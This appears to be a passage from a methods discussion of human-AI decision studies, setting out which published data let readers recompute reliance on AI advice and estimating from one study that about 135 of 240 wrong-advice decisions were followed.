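What readers can recalculate depends on how detailed the published data are.

| What a two-stage study publishes | What readers can calculate |
|---|---|
| Totals for the eight patterns in each group | Accuracy and every pooled rate |
| The eight counts for each person | Also averages across people, the number of undefined scores, and intervals that allow for differences between people |
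| One row per decision, with labels for the person and the item | Also regressions, and rates for easy and hard items |

Each row needs the first answer, the AI's advice, the final answer and the ground truth. If the rows record the answers themselves, they also work for questions with more than two options. He and colleagues published their data and code, so readers can recalculate the published rates under other rules.

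A one-stage study can report how often people followed or rejected right and wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives these four outcomes as shares of all decisions for each group. Each group made 960 decisions, 240 of them with wrong advice. From the reported shares, people who saw only the overall verdict followed the wrong advice about 135 times. Estimating how many of those 135 answers the advice had changed also requires knowing how many unaided people gave each answer to each item.
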